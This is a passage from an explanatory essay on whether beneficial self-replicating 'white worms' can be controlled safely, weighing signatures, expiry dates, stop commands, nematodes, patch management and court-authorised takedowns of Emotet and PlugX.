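A signature shows who produced a program and whether it has changed since. It can detect accidental damage as well as tampering, so it might have prevented the overnight failure at PARC if the copies were arriving corrupted. But the PARC worms' segments sent out copies of the running program, including its current data, and any change to signed contents invalidates the signature. To use signatures, the worms would have had to keep their changing data separate from their signed code.

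A valid signature doesn't mean that a program is harmless. Bontchev accepted that a producer could sign malicious code, but thought this no more likely than Microsoft shipping a Trojan horse with its word processor. The victim would at least have proof of where the code came from. That proof is much weaker if someone has stolen the secret key, which Wifatch's creators warned might happen to theirs.

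Limiting the number of copies requires an accurate count. A program can fairly easily check whether another copy is running on the same machine, as Welchia did, but that check doesn't limit how many machines the program spreads to. To limit the total, the copies have to stay in contact, and the PARC worms could exceed their limit when a network fault separated their segments.

Cohen's rule about useful work avoided this problem because no copy needed information about the others. But the rule set no maximum number of copies. In the earlier example, a faulty program that produced a million temporary files an hour could support 10,000 copies of the maintenance program.

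An expiry date needs no communication. A copy on a disconnected machine can still remove itself if the clock is right and the program checks it, which Welchia did only when it started. The author also has to choose the date in advance. In Weaver and Ellis's simulation of a worm and an anti-worm, the worm infected half its hosts within about 15 minutes, so even a one-day limit would have been far too long. If the date is too early, the program may stop before it has finished its work.

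A stop command can end a program as soon as its author notices a problem, but it has to reach every copy. The PARC command reached them all because every running segment was on a network that the researchers controlled. On the Internet, some machines will be switched off or disconnected when the command goes out. Suppose a worm is on 100,000 vulnerable machines and the command misses 1% of them. When those 1,000 machines come back online, a worm that doubles every hour could reach 64,000 machines in six hours. The author would have to keep repeating the command for as long as any copy might return.

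The stop command also needs a signature, since otherwise anyone could send it. As at PARC, it does nothing for a machine that has already crashed.

### Nematodes and the travelling laptop

Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, tried to control where a worm could go. He called his beneficial worms "nematodes". Weaver and Ellis describe three ways a nematode might get permission to enter a machine. The machine could hold a token that allowed the nematode in, a central server could authorise each move, or the nematode could carry a map of permitted moves.

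The map is more flexible than a plain list of addresses because the targets it allows can depend on where the nematode already is. For example, it might let a copy inside a company's private network attack other addresses in the same private range. This seems sensible, since from inside the company those addresses belong to the company's machines.

But many organisations use the same private addresses. Weaver and Ellis consider an employee who takes an infected laptop to another organisation's network, where it might get an address in the same private range. Even a nematode that obeyed the map could then attack the other organisation's machines, some of which might be critical.

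A central server could prevent this if each copy treated no reply as a refusal. A copy on the travelling laptop would then do nothing unless it could still reach the server. If it could, the server would need to identify each target by something more reliable than its private address.

A mistake in a target list also matters more for a nematode than for an ordinary vulnerability scanner, which checks machines for flaws from a fixed place. A scanner given one wrong address checks one wrong machine, but a nematode might infect that machine and spread from there. Weaver and Ellis add that infecting a machine is likely to disrupt it more than scanning it would.

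A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that a malicious worm could use a list of known machines to find targets faster. A well-intentioned worm's author would therefore have to keep the list secret while giving every copy enough of it to spread.

### The argument from cooperation

Tokens and authorisation servers would fix much of this, but Weaver and Ellis reply that an administrator who can set them up could use patch management instead. Their case against white worms can be put as two premises and a conclusion:

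1. Reliable control of a self-copying program needs the cooperation of the owners whose machines it enters.
2. Where owners cooperate, patch management can do the job without self-copying.
3. Controlled self-copying is therefore rarely needed, and uncontrolled self-copying is unsafe.

A company can combine patch management with a system that refuses network access to any machine without the required software. The administrator can then send patches only to those machines.

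Patch management can also be faster than a worm, because the server already knows where the machines are and can connect to them in advance. On a suitable network, the server can send the same data to all of them at once. Patch management costs money and needs testing, but Weaver and Ellis argue that a well-run company needs it anyway for ordinary updates.

The first premise is more convincing about what a program does to a machine than about how far it spreads. Welchia's expiry date worked reasonably well without help from owners, and Symantec reported no damage from Wifatch while its creators controlled it through signed commands. But the people who wrote these programs couldn't know what each infected machine was for. Weaver and Ellis give the example of a patch that requires a restart, which might do more harm to a critical machine than the infection would.

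Even good information about a machine goes out of date. Cobb and Lee ask what happens if the owner changes the software just before the program arrives. They point out that commercial software companies test their products extensively and still keep engineers on standby at every launch. The author of an anti-worm has less information and can't easily offer support to strangers.

Neglected devices are the hardest case for the argument. An owner who has forgotten about a router will not install patch management on it, so the second premise doesn't apply. Weaver and Ellis give good reasons not to send a worm, but following their advice leaves the router vulnerable. Manufacturers can make devices that fetch signed updates automatically, though this does little for the devices already in people's homes.

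Weaver and Ellis also admit that patch management can't reliably clean a machine after an infection, because malicious programs often disable the tools that would remove them. A white worm would do no better if the attacker had closed the flaw it needed to get in.

The second premise doesn't require a central server either. Computers whose owners have agreed can pass updates to one another, and Windows can already fetch parts of an update from other PCs. In the discussion on Schneier's blog, the reader who warned about lists noted that this saves the original distributor bandwidth but makes updates harder to trust, because they might come from anyone. A computer that checks the producer's signature on an update doesn't have to trust the computer that passed it on.

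Central distribution does not prevent serious mistakes either. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. CrowdStrike had the owners' cooperation and could stop distribution, which let it protect machines that had not yet received the update but did not prevent a very large failure.

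### The antivirus update

Bontchev offered a counterexample to the claim that controlled self-copying is unnecessary. Suppose a company wants the latest antivirus software on all of its thousands of PCs, and a new version comes out about once a month. Technicians going from desk to desk would have to start again before they had finished, and many users would ignore a reminder to install the update themselves.

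In the arrangement Bontchev described, part of the antivirus package runs on the network and checks each PC that tries to log in. If the PC has an old version, the program offers to update it. If the user accepts, the program copies the new files over and restarts the PC. If the user refuses, the PC can't use the network. Bontchev argued that this arrangement met all twelve objections, and wrote that several antivirus companies were already using it.

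The scheme Bontchev described works, but it is a weak argument for worms because it is very close to the combination of patch management and access control that Weaver and Ellis recommended twelve years later. Bontchev counted it as a virus because it fits Cohen's broad definition, and he acknowledged that most people wouldn't call it one.

The package may not be self-copying in the usual sense. Bontchev noted that the PCs would not receive the code for copying if they didn't need it. In that case the server makes all the copies, and the copies on the PCs can't spread further. He also described a version in which the whole package moves from server to server and distributes updates from each one. That version does copy itself, but only within a network whose owner has chosen to use it.

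The example therefore supports the argument from cooperation more than it weakens it. But it limits the conclusion slightly, because some self-copying within one organisation's network can be both useful and safe.

The argument also applies less to uses other than repair. The PARC worms looked for idle machines and replaced the ones they lost, which patch management doesn't do. But programs can use idle computers without copying themselves. Crockford thought there were better ways to build adaptive programs that run on many machines. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, ran on millions of home computers using software that volunteers installed themselves.

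### Whether the spreading is itself the harm

Schneier goes further than Weaver and Ellis. In his 2003 essay, he argues that the way a worm spreads is "inherently bad", so a worm is bad regardless of its payload, the part that does its work after it arrives.

Schneier's reasoning is partly about the owner's choice and partly about mistakes. Administrators know that a patch can work on one machine and break the next. Schneier says that everyone who distributes software automatically has at some point destroyed the software on hundreds of machines by pressing a button. Those administrators could at least stop the process when they saw the problem. He finds worms that were meant to be destructive but turned out harmless even more revealing, because they too did not do what their authors expected.

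This is a strong argument against programs that enter uninvited. A worm that uses somebody's computer and network without permission does them some wrong, even if the repair works perfectly. But "inherently" is too strong for the PARC worms, which ran on machines whose users had accepted the arrangement, or for a program that follows Bontchev's design, which would spread slowly and only where people wanted it. Schneier would say these limits make it a worse worm, and Bontchev would presumably have agreed.

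### Removal by court order

Police have cleaned some neglected computers without releasing a worm. Many malicious programs regularly contact a server for instructions, and if the authorities control that server, they can use it to disable the program.

Emotet was a malicious program that criminals used to install other harmful software. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice announced that foreign police, working with the FBI, had replaced the Emotet file on servers in their own countries with a file written by law enforcement. Infected computers downloaded the new file as a routine update, and it cut them off from the criminals. It did not remove other malicious software that Emotet had already installed. The department said that about 1.6 million computers worldwide, including more than 45,000 in the United States, appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021.

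The operation against PlugX, a program that hackers backed by the Chinese government used to steal information, went further by deleting the program from infected computers. A French security company, Sekoia.io, had found that one version would remove itself on command. According to the Department of Justice's announcement of January 2025, the FBI first tested the command and confirmed that it did not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents. The FBI obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024. When the last one expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States.

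The owners had not agreed in advance to either operation. In the PlugX case, a court gave permission in their place, and the FBI arranged for internet providers to notify the owners afterwards. This arrangement is weaker than an owner's consent, but the author of an anti-worm has neither.

The method also avoids most of the control problems of a worm. The infected computers contact the server, so nobody has to scan for them. The removal command doesn't copy itself, so the authorities can choose which computers receive it and stop sending it if the first few deletions go wrong. The FBI's warrants covered only computers in the United States. Weaver and Ellis warn that a worm, even one approved by a government, could cross a border, break another country's laws and, if it did enough damage, look like an act of war.

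But this works only when the authorities can take over the server and the malicious program has a suitable command or update system. It doesn't patch the computer or change a weak password, so the computer may be infected again. This version of PlugX also spread through USB drives, so an infected drive could reinfect a computer that the FBI had cleaned.
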